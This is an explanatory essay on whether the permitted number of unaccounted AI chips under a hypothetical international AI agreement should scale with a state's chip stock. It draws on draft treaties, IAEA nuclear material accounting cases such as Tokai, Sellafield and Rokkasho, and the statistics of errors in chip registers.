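# Whether the tolerance for unaccounted AI chips should grow with a state's economy

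## What is a tolerance for unaccounted AI chips, and why would an agreement need one?

A tolerance for unaccounted AI chips is a limit on how many such chips a state may be unable to account for under an international agreement that restricts AI development. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts depend heavily on governments knowing where the chips are, because training a frontier AI model takes thousands of them. A count of millions of objects is never exact, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how large a gap to accept.

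Three hypothetical states, A, B and C, have declared 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 AI chips respectively. In each state, inspectors fail to find 0.1% of the declared chips, which is 10,000 chips in State A, 1,000 in State B and 100 in State C. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden computing capacity, estimates that 100 chips with their equipment fit in a 12-metre container, while 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts around the clock.

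State A's government can argue that its bookkeeping is just as good as State C's and that it deserves the same treatment. State C's government can reply that 10,000 chips do the same work in either state, and that nobody would let State C lose track of 10,000, a tenth of its chips. Setting the tolerance as a percentage accepts State A's argument, while setting it as a fixed number accepts State C's.

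### Why chips, and how to add them up

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built or widely used for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for counting these chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors have few places to start. Data centres are harder to track because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of a single site with 100,000, and a determined state can probably hide 5,000 chips. Chips that go missing are hard to recover because, from a distance, they look like any other computer.

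Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them would mislead. They are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total computation used to train a model, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. The stocks of States A, B and C are all in H100e.

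Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft treaty uses the combined speed of a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria from US export controls. The choice of definition matters for any tolerance because if the parties later decided to count powerful gaming cards as AI chips, the number of unaccounted chips would immediately jump, even if no chips had been moved.

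### How a count would work

MIRI's draft treaty describes the bookkeeping in the most detail. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state gives a technical body a register of its larger groups of chips, with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The state updates the register at least every 90 days. Monitors at the factories follow new chips from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. Owners must give 14 days' notice and get approval before selling or moving chips. Broken chips stay on the register as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, which stops owners from reporting chips as scrapped and then using them elsewhere.

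Inspectors then compare the books with the machine halls. In Scher and Thiergart's version they check a random sample of the chips that ought to be in each hall, and cameras watch for removals between visits. The sum is simple:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − certified destruction

gap = expected stock − stock found

Suppose State B opened the year with 900,000 H100e, received 180,000, shipped out 30,000 and destroyed 50,000. It should then have 1 million. If inspectors conclude that it has 999,000, the gap is 1,000, or 0.1%. That gap could come from errors such as a late sales report, a destruction certificate with the wrong quantity, or an unrepresentative inspection sample.

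New chips are easier to account for because they can be tracked from the factory. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of chips already in the world, only uncertain public estimates. Scher and colleagues would monitor the largest clusters first. Monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and those between 16 and 100 within two years. The timetable entry for single chips is "Never", so even the strictest published scheme is based on the premise that some chips will stay uncounted.

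### Missing chips and unreported chips

A chip is unaccounted for if it is *missing*, meaning it was recorded but inspectors cannot find it, or *unreported*, meaning it was never recorded. Unaccounted compute is the combined compute of missing and unreported chips.

Missing chips are easier to deal with than unreported ones. The register limits how many can be missing, serial numbers may identify them, and the last known owner has to answer questions. Many will have innocent explanations. With unreported chips, inspectors may have nothing to look for. A state could account for every chip at its declared facilities and still keep others in an undeclared warehouse. A percentage of the declared stock therefore measures missing chips fairly well but is of little use for unreported ones, which are in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

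Smuggled chips fall in between, because the manufacturer has a record of making them but no state has a record of owning them. Comparing world production with all declarations would show that such chips exist, but not how many are in State A, B or C. Koopmanschap and Barten report a rough version of this comparison, in which the research organisation Epoch AI used public data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace much of this remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unexplained. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, a wide range that reflects how little people outside the trade know.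 Treaty inspectors with access to sales records should be able to trace more chips than outsiders using public sources, although nobody has tried this yet.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into separate tasks. One is to check that known data centres are not doing unexplained work, and another is to check that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A chip count alone cannot complete the first task, because a chip can be exactly where the register lists it and still be training a forbidden model. A tolerance for unaccounted chips covers only chips whose location is in doubt.

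### The permitted amount and the alarm level

A legal rule that allowed no unaccounted chips would put every large state in breach from the first inspection. Under MIRI's draft, a breach can lead to sanctions and, in the extreme, to other states acting to disrupt the offender's AI development. Zero is still reasonable as a goal, and Koopmanschap and Barten's own test of success comes close to it, since detection succeeds only when no facility above the agreed size remains unknown. Judging each case separately would also have a drawback, because under the same draft special "challenge" inspections must be approved by a council that at first consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. A figure agreed in advance would leave less room for dispute over whether unaccounted chips in one of those two countries deserve attention.

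"Tolerance" can mean two things. The *permitted amount* is the quantity of unaccounted compute that the parties consider an acceptable risk, and it depends on what someone could do with the chips. The *alarm level* is the measured gap at which inspectors open an investigation, and it depends on how accurately they can count. In nuclear safeguards, the counterpart to the permitted amount is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a first bomb cannot be ruled out (8 kilograms for plutonium). It does not depend on how accurately inspectors can measure the material.

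An invented example shows how much the two can differ. The parties decide that no state may have more than 1,000 H100e unaccounted for. The standard deviation of the inspectors' counts, which measures how widely they scatter around the true number, is 20 H100e in State C and 2,000 in State A, or 0.02% of each state's declared stock. The example assumes that errors follow a bell curve and grow in proportion to the stock, which may not be true of real errors.

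In State C, inspectors can set the alarm level at 60. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 740 counts, and a real loss would set off the alarm long before the loss reached 1,000. In State A, an alarm level of 1,000 would go off in roughly three counts out of ten even with no chips missing. To reduce false alarms to about one count in 44, inspectors have to raise the alarm level to 4,000. They would then catch a true gap of 1,000 only about one time in 15, and a true gap of 4,000 half the time.

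This arithmetic doesn't show whether 1,000 chips are dangerous. When State A's negotiators ask for a larger tolerance, they may want an alarm level of 4,000, so that State A isn't accused over noise, or a permitted amount of 4,000, so that it can have more chips that nobody can see. A negotiator can grant the first request and refuse the second. State A would then have no right to the extra 3,000 H100e, but it would have a fair chance of not being caught with them. That is an uncomfortable result for an agreement, and the remedy might be a better count in State A rather than a looser rule. Much of the quarrel over scaling arises because some people use "tolerance" to argue about measurement and others use it to argue about danger.

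### What published proposals limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set numerical limits: MIRI's draft treaty and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Miotti and colleagues, and by Aguirre, all from 2025. The other four deal with verification methods and do not set numerical limits. The table follows their comparison. The H100e figures in brackets are conversions at 990 trillion FLOP/s per H100e.

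| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100e), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

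Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) because it is below the level at which they expect AI trained with current methods to be dangerous, and leaves some margin for better methods. It is slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025; the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Their proposal would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Its threshold of 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to spare hobbyists while ensuring that any group of chips below it is too slow to be useful, since 16 H100e would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

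None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten selected sets a national tolerance for unaccounted chips. They chose proposals that describe enforcement or verification in detail, so a text outside the eight may set one. Under MIRI's draft, groups of up to 16 H100e may stay outside the monitored facilities, provided that their owners do not network them together, move them between sites to escape monitoring or use them for banned training. State A's 10,000 missing chips would make 625 such groups, and the draft does not limit their number. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once the larger clusters are on the register, but a treaty would need a fallback in case that forecast proved wrong.

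In their commentary, they explain why a state must track down old chips as well as new ones. They argue that monitoring a large fraction of chips is not enough, because a small share of a large total is still a large number. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, write that governments can be confident if "nearly all" chips are accounted for and doing something harmless. "Nearly all" sounds like a percentage, but they give no figure. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Taken as a hint about what matters, that scope would include State A's 10,000 missing chips but not State C's 100, even though the percentage is the same.

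The spread in the table also means that no single permitted amount could serve all four proposals. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP would take a hidden stock a thousand times larger than breaking one at 10^24, given the same chips and length of time. The right amount would also change as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips. If that trend continues, a permitted amount tied to danger would have to shrink, whatever happens to the state's economy.

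### Where the talks stand

Governments are not close to negotiating any of this. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were still relying on direct contact.

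Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were modest. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best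 option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

As of late November 2026, none of these accounts mentions a count of chips, an exchange of chip figures or a limit on how many chips either country may own. Where chips do come up, the discussion is about denying access to them. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The United States and nine partner countries also pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

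## Do nuclear safeguards allow larger programmes larger losses?

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious precedent for giving State A a larger tolerance than State C. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. For decades, its inspectors have accepted larger amounts of unaccounted material at larger plants. Whether this supports State A's case depends on whether large programmes were entitled to lose more material or inspectors simply had no better way of measuring it.

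### Balancing the books

Inspectors check a material balance for each plant, which works much like the sum for chips. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF is negative when a plant seems to hold more plutonium than it should. Where the plant has to measure its material, each of the four terms in the sum has its own error, so MUF is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. The standard deviation of MUF combines these four errors.

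The size of those errors depends on the form of the material. In *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the IAEA (1985) distinguished items from bulk material. Items include fuel assemblies and sealed containers, and as long as they stay intact, the agency normally expects no difference between the records and the count. Bulk material is powder, pellets, solution or scrap, and some difference always remains. The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment and some leaves with the waste. AI chips are separate items, and if inspectors can count them as reliably as fuel assemblies, the main reason for leniency at large nuclear plants does not apply to them.

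The significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is the same for every state. One argument for varying it is that more skilled states need less material for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that a state with little technical skill would need about 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb and a highly skilled one about 3 kg. If the threshold followed skill, the most advanced states would have the smallest one, which State A would not like. Cochran wants the significant quantity cut to about an eighth of its current value for every state.

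A uniform threshold can still favour large programmes if inspectors apply it plant by plant, because a state with ten plants could then lose almost 8 kg of plutonium from each without exceeding it. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described a partial remedy. In 1993 the IAEA adopted the goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, or 8 kg of plutonium, from all of a state's plants combined. It began to visit some small sites four times a year instead of once, although most of its detailed criteria still applied to single plants. Under the new goal, the tolerated loss did not grow with the number of plants a state had.

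### How large a loss has to be before inspectors can see it

In 1977 a group of outside experts advising the IAEA proposed that inspectors aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5%. According to Cochran, the experts offered these figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

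The two percentages determine how large a loss must be before accounting can reliably reveal it. The derivation again assumes that errors follow a bell curve:

1. If nothing is missing, MUF scatters around zero. Chance alone pushes it above 1.645 standard deviations in 5% of balances, so inspectors who accept 5% false alarms set the alarm level there.
2. If plutonium really is missing, MUF scatters around the missing amount. As in State A's chip count, inspectors would catch a loss equal to the alarm level only half the time.
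3. To catch a loss 95% of the time, inspectors need it to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level.

The detectable loss is therefore 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations. With a 90% chance of detection, it would be 2.93.

At a reprocessing plant, the standard deviation is roughly a fixed percentage of the plutonium that passes through between two inventories. Random errors partly cancel out over many batches, but a biased instrument misreads every batch in the same direction, and OTA counted such biases among the main sources of error. This gives the formula for what the IAEA called the expected accountancy capability, E:

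E = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput

OTA calculated the standard deviation for plants of three sizes, assuming a 1% error, one inventory a year and spent fuel containing 0.8% plutonium. Multiplying each standard deviation by 3.29 gives the detectable loss.

| Spent fuel processed per year | Plutonium throughput | Standard deviation | Loss detectable 95% of the time | In significant quantities |
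|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes | 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |
| 100 tonnes | 800 kg | 8 kg | 26 kg | 3 |
| 800 tonnes | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg | 26 |

The largest size is that of Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known estimate for it in 1990, and *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisited his argument. With a 1% error, Miller put E at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. His figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg, which is why it is higher than OTA's.

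Lyman takes the 246 kg to mean that a diversion must be larger than that before inspectors can conclude with 95% certainty that it happened. That slightly overstates the problem, since a measured gap of 123 kg would already set off the alarm. But the accounts are nearly useless for detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth, or 8 kg. With a standard deviation of 75 kg, such a loss would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

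Inspectors could also lower the alarm level and accept more false alarms. In OTA's example, a plant's loss must reach 16 kg to have a 95% chance of detection. Halving the alarm level there would give inspectors a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, but about one balance in five would produce a false alarm. Lyman favours moving in this direction and compares it to airport security, where people have accepted more false alarms since the attacks of 11 September 2001. OTA warned that inspectors might stop taking frequent alarms seriously. The gain at Rokkasho would be small in any case. On Miller's figures, halving the alarm level there would give a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 123 kg, which is still 15 significant quantities.

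### A standard that grew with the plant

In the 1980s the IAEA used a working standard that did grow with the plant. This accountancy verification goal was the smallest diversion inspectors should be able to detect from the accounts alone. For plants handling items, it was one significant quantity. For reprocessing plants, OTA reports, it was 8 kg or 3.3% of the annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3% is E with an error of 1%. A plant processing up to about 30 tonnes of fuel a year therefore had a goal of 8 kg. Tokai, a 90-tonne-a-year plant in Japan, would have had a goal of about 24 kg on OTA's assumptions.

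This is the closest nuclear safeguards have come to a scaling rule, at least in the IAEA's published standards. But the goal depended on how much plutonium passed through a single plant, so a rich country without a large reprocessing plant gained nothing from it. The goal described what inspectors could detect, and the significant quantity stayed at 8 kg. The IAEA argued in 1985 that a goal above one significant quantity was not a failure of safeguards, because inspectors still had some chance of detecting a smaller diversion. It also undertook to investigate every anomaly. In the terms used for chips, the goal relaxed the alarm level but left the permitted amount unchanged.

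Even this concession created an opening for cheats, because any tolerance that grows with measured error gives a dishonest operator a reason to measure badly. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a theft includes "diversion into MUF", which means falsifying measurements so that stolen material looks like ordinary error. OTA described another method, in which an operator adds and removes material at random while inspectors are establishing the plant's normal error. The plant then appears less accurate than it is, so later thefts are harder to distinguish from ordinary error.

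Inspectors also need to know the size of the measurement error before they can tell whether a gap is too big. OTA found that data on these errors were often incomplete or poor, so inspectors rarely had firm grounds for challenging an operator's figures. The IAEA later began to compare its own measurements with the operators' and collected more than 50,000 pairs of measurements. Negotiators who write a percentage into an AI agreement before anyone has run a trial count would lack good data on errors, as the earlier inspectors did.

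The safeguards criteria that the IAEA introduced in 1991 do not include the accountancy verification goal, and Lyman could not find it in the agency's 2001 glossary either. He writes that some people saw its removal as an attempt to tighten the standards, but he thinks it could also have been a way to hide "embarrassingly poor capabilities". OTA's account fits the first explanation, since it links the change to better measurement techniques and inspection practices.

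For large reprocessing plants, the second reading has more support. The IAEA expected a 1% error when closing a material balance in both 1990 and 2001, so the loss it could detect had not shrunk. On either reading, the IAEA no longer had a goal that grew with the plant. Its goal for large plants was 8 kg, which it could not show it was meeting.

### Gaps at Tokai and Sellafield

A fuel factory at Tokai shows how a large gap could build up without any theft. The factory opened in 1988 to make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, and plutonium powder soon collected in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle the material. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an error of about 15%. Lyman writes that even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence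 that somebody had taken a significant quantity.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted. The dispute became public in May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, revealed the gap. The IAEA replied that it had been checking the trapped plutonium every month and was discussing a schedule for recovering it. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million replacing old gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. That was two and a half years after the dispute became public, while the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

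At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, part of the problem was the estimate of how much plutonium had arrived. Reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains, and the plant can measure it only after dissolving the fuel. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount delivered since 1977, a shortfall of about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium processed there. A few months later, it attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, which left 59 kg unexplained.

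Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. If the revised figure is right, the unexplained loss was less than 1% of what the plant had processed. Auditors in most industries would accept a loss that small, but by the IAEA's measure it was enough for seven bombs.

The third case comes from a country with nuclear weapons. In February 2005, an audit at Sellafield in north-west England showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, between three and four significant quantities. Lyman attributes the figure to the whole site, while *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) attributes it to the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), said the figure did not mean any material had left its plants, and called the accounting at Thorp, the site's large reprocessing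 plant, the most advanced in the world.

Three months later, the public learned that a pipe at Thorp had been leaking. About 83 cubic metres of solution had escaped, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounting staff were the first to notice something odd, but only in March 2005, some eight months after the leak began. The plutonium was still inside the plant, but the leak shows how long an amount close to Miller's 246 kg could go unnoticed in a modern plant.

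Neither Lyman's paper nor the later one reports evidence that anyone stole plutonium in these cases. The inspectors also did not treat the gaps as something the plants were entitled to. The IAEA pressed for the Tokai gloveboxes to be opened, and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, called the MUF at a French fuel plant "unacceptable" in 2002, although it took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. Lyman complains that the IAEA lets gaps go unresolved for years because it is reluctant to call them violations. This is a kind of tolerance, but it came from delay and the lack of a better measurement.

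### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

The 246 kg is the limit of annual accounting alone, and inspectors also use other measures. They put seals on containers, point cameras at places where material moves, and check a plant's pipework against its drawings during construction. Plutonium is also harder to steal early in the process, when it is in a dilute, highly radioactive solution. According to OTA, a thief would have to remove about 4,000 litres of this solution to get 8 kg of plutonium, compared with 30 to 40 litres at the concentrated end.

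OTA concluded that judging safeguards by measurement error alone underestimates them, although nobody can quantify how much the other measures add. The IAEA treats seals and cameras as a supplement to material accounting. They can block many routes out of a plant, but in the agency's view only the accounts can positively show that nothing is missing. Kuperman and colleagues add that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for inspectors to watch or seal them all.

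In near-real-time accounting, inspectors reduce the error in each balance by closing it every month, week or day instead of once a year, using instruments inside the plant. For an 800-tonne plant, OTA's standard deviation falls from 64 kg for a yearly balance to 5.3 kg for a monthly one, and the detectable loss falls to about 17.5 kg. This works best against a sudden theft. Somebody who took 2 kg a month would stay far below each month's alarm level and have 24 kg after a year.

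To catch slow thefts, inspectors also add up the monthly results. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, while a steady theft adds to it every month. A constant measurement bias also builds up, so inspectors first need a period without theft to learn what is normal for the plant. A 1985 German study cited by OTA put the detection limit at about 17 kg for sudden thefts and 24 kg for slow ones. Another estimated 15 to 30 kg. These figures are far below 246 kg but still above 8 kg.

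Practice has been less encouraging than these estimates. In 2001, four years before the leak at Thorp came to light, a joint paper by BNFL and Euratom described near-real-time accounting there as "fully operational". Kuperman and colleagues report that one of the systems for measuring plutonium inside the process at Rokkasho had an error of 6%. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even with an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8%, the system could not come close to detecting the loss of one significant quantity. She later called for additional measures, many of which could be random inspections at short notice. Kuperman and colleagues found in 2014 that these measures were still not in place.

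Some observers think the shortfall hardly matters in Japan. According to OTA, they argue that a Japanese government that wanted bombs would be more likely to build a secret plant or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than to skim plutonium from an inspected plant, and that inspectors would certainly notice a diversion large enough for a big arsenal. Critics reply that even a few bombs would have large political and military effects. They also point out that the IAEA is not allowed to discriminate between its members, so it would find it hard to refuse a less stable country what it accepts in Japan.

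### What the rules do scale

The formal rules vary the amount of inspection with the size of the programme. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document on which NPT safeguards agreements are based, a plant with less than 5 "effective kilograms" of nuclear material (for plutonium, the actual weight) gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium, the upper limit on routine inspection is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E now stands for effective kilograms, or 450 person-days, whichever is greater. Once the limit is above 450, four times as much plutonium doubles it. OTA expected Rokkasho to need about 45 inspectors, at a time when the IAEA had about 200 inspectors and assistants worldwide.

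INFCIRC/153 also lets states exempt some material from safeguards. Under paragraph 37, as OTA summarises it, a state can ask to exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and larger amounts of less dangerous uranium. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity. These limits are the same for a state with an 800-tonne reprocessing plant as for a state with a single laboratory. Separate provisions cover gram quantities used in instruments and a type of plutonium unsuited to weapons.

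States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine safeguards procedures while their holdings stay below fixed limits. The IAEA tightened the standard text in 2005, and states under the revised version must report what they hold and accept inspections.

The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states have a lasting privilege, because the treaty does not oblige them to put their civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. All five have nevertheless offered some of these plants for inspection. The privilege comes from their legal status, which a larger economy does not help a country acquire.

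State A's negotiators can therefore cite nuclear practice to support a higher alarm level, provided that errors in chip counts grow as they do with plutonium, but not to support a larger permitted amount. The IAEA tolerated gaps that it could not eliminate through measurement, and for a time it lowered its detection goal for large plants, but none of these standards gave a state with a large programme the right to lose more plutonium than a state with a small one.

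## Does the error in a chip count grow with the size of the chip base?

Chips with serial numbers should be as easy to count as sealed fuel assemblies, where nuclear inspectors expect the count to match the records. State A would then have more chips to count than State C but no reason to miscount them, and the alarm level could be close to zero for both states.

A recent audit suggests that counting chips accurately won't be so easy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses.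 Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census", according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

Whether or not Nvidia's later statement is right, its count of these chips, which it designed, began with a gap of 37%. If the statement is right, the 50,000 chips were never lost and the auditors had not looked in every building. Otherwise, some of them may be in China.

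### How chip records go wrong

Some errors in a register have ordinary causes. A company sells a server and deletes it from its books before the buyer has entered it. A technician throws out a dead chip without getting a destruction certificate. A repair shop sends back a replacement with a different serial number, so the total is right but one registered chip is missing and another chip is unreported. Other chips never enter the register, perhaps because the owner bought them before it existed.

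Some chips are still in transit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, generally counts a chip when the manufacturer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. It can then take weeks or months before a data centre switches the chip on.

Serial numbers help only after somebody has found the chip. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a restricted Nvidia rack in documents a Shanghai company had submitted to Chinese regulators. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* did not establish how it had reached Shanghai. According to a Russian trade report, Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, Gigabyte has since matched the serial numbers to a shipment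 to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The known trail ends there. A register of every later sale would have extended it if the sellers had reported truthfully.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

How fast the total error grows depends on whether the individual errors are connected. Suppose that one record in a hundred is wrong, that each goes wrong independently, like a typing slip, and that each record stands for one chip of 1 H100e. The standard deviation of the number of wrong records is then:

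√(stock × error rate × (1 − error rate))

This gives a standard deviation of about 315 chips for State A's 10 million and 31 for State C's 100,000. State A has a hundred times as many chips but only ten times the standard deviation, because independent errors partly cancel. In the invented counts, the standard deviation grew in proportion to the chip base, from 20 in State C to 2,000 in State A. With only independent errors, State A's would have been 200.

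The formula gives the scatter around the average gap but not the average itself. State A has about 100,000 wrong records. If half list a chip that is gone and half omit a chip that is there, the errors cancel out on average and the gap scatters around zero by about 316 chips. If all of them list chips that are gone, State A is about 100,000 chips short and State C about 1,000, so the gap grows in proportion to the stock.

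Inspectors who knew that the records were 1% too high could correct for it. But if they knew the error rate only to within 0.1 percentage points, the corrected count would still be uncertain by 10,000 chips in State A and 100 in State C. The records share this bias, so, like the error of a biased instrument at a reprocessing plant, it does not cancel however many records there are.

Scrapping could easily produce an error that grows with the chip base. If 1% of chips fail each year and a tenth of those are scrapped without a certificate, the register will be 0.1% too high after one year and about 0.5% too high after five, unless a physical count corrects it.

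When a count contains both kinds of error, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two standard deviations. The table keeps the 1% rate of independent errors and varies the typical size of the shared bias.

| Shared bias | State A (10 million) | State B (1 million) | State C (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 315 | 99 | 31 |
| 0.001% | 330 | 100 | 31 |
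| 0.01% | 1,048 | 141 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 10,005 | 1,005 | 105 |

With a bias of 0.1%, State A's error is 95 times State C's, so a tolerance proportional to the stock would fit the errors well. With a bias of 0.001%, State A's error is only about ten times as large, and a proportional tolerance would be far larger than State A's errors require. State A's case for proportional scaling therefore depends on how much shared bias remains after its officials have removed what they can.

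States can probably remove much of the proportional error in their chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If State A's stock grew at that pace, it would be adding about 25,000 H100e a day, and two registers that closed a day apart would differ by that amount. In State C they would differ by about 250. This error is proportional to the stock, and the two offices could remove it by agreeing on a closing time. Operators of a reprocessing plant have no such easy remedy for plutonium that sticks to the pipes.

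Real errors will often fall between the two extremes, because a faulty inventory system affects one company's records but not its competitors'. Suppose that each company in State A has a bias of 0.1%, unrelated to the others. The national error is about 4,500 chips if five companies of equal size own all the chips, and 1,000 if a hundred do. The actual industry is closer to the five-company case. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Errors average out less when ownership is this concentrated, but inspectors can cover most of the stock by checking only a few companies' systems.

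Errors also come in batches. The rack in Shanghai was of a type that holds 72 AI chips, so one wrong entry would put the count off by 72. If all chips sat in such racks and 1% of the rack entries were wrong, the standard deviation of the count would be about 2,670 chips in State A and 267 in State C. The error still grows with the square root of the stock, so the smaller state's error is larger relative to its stock, at 0.27% compared with 0.03% for State A.

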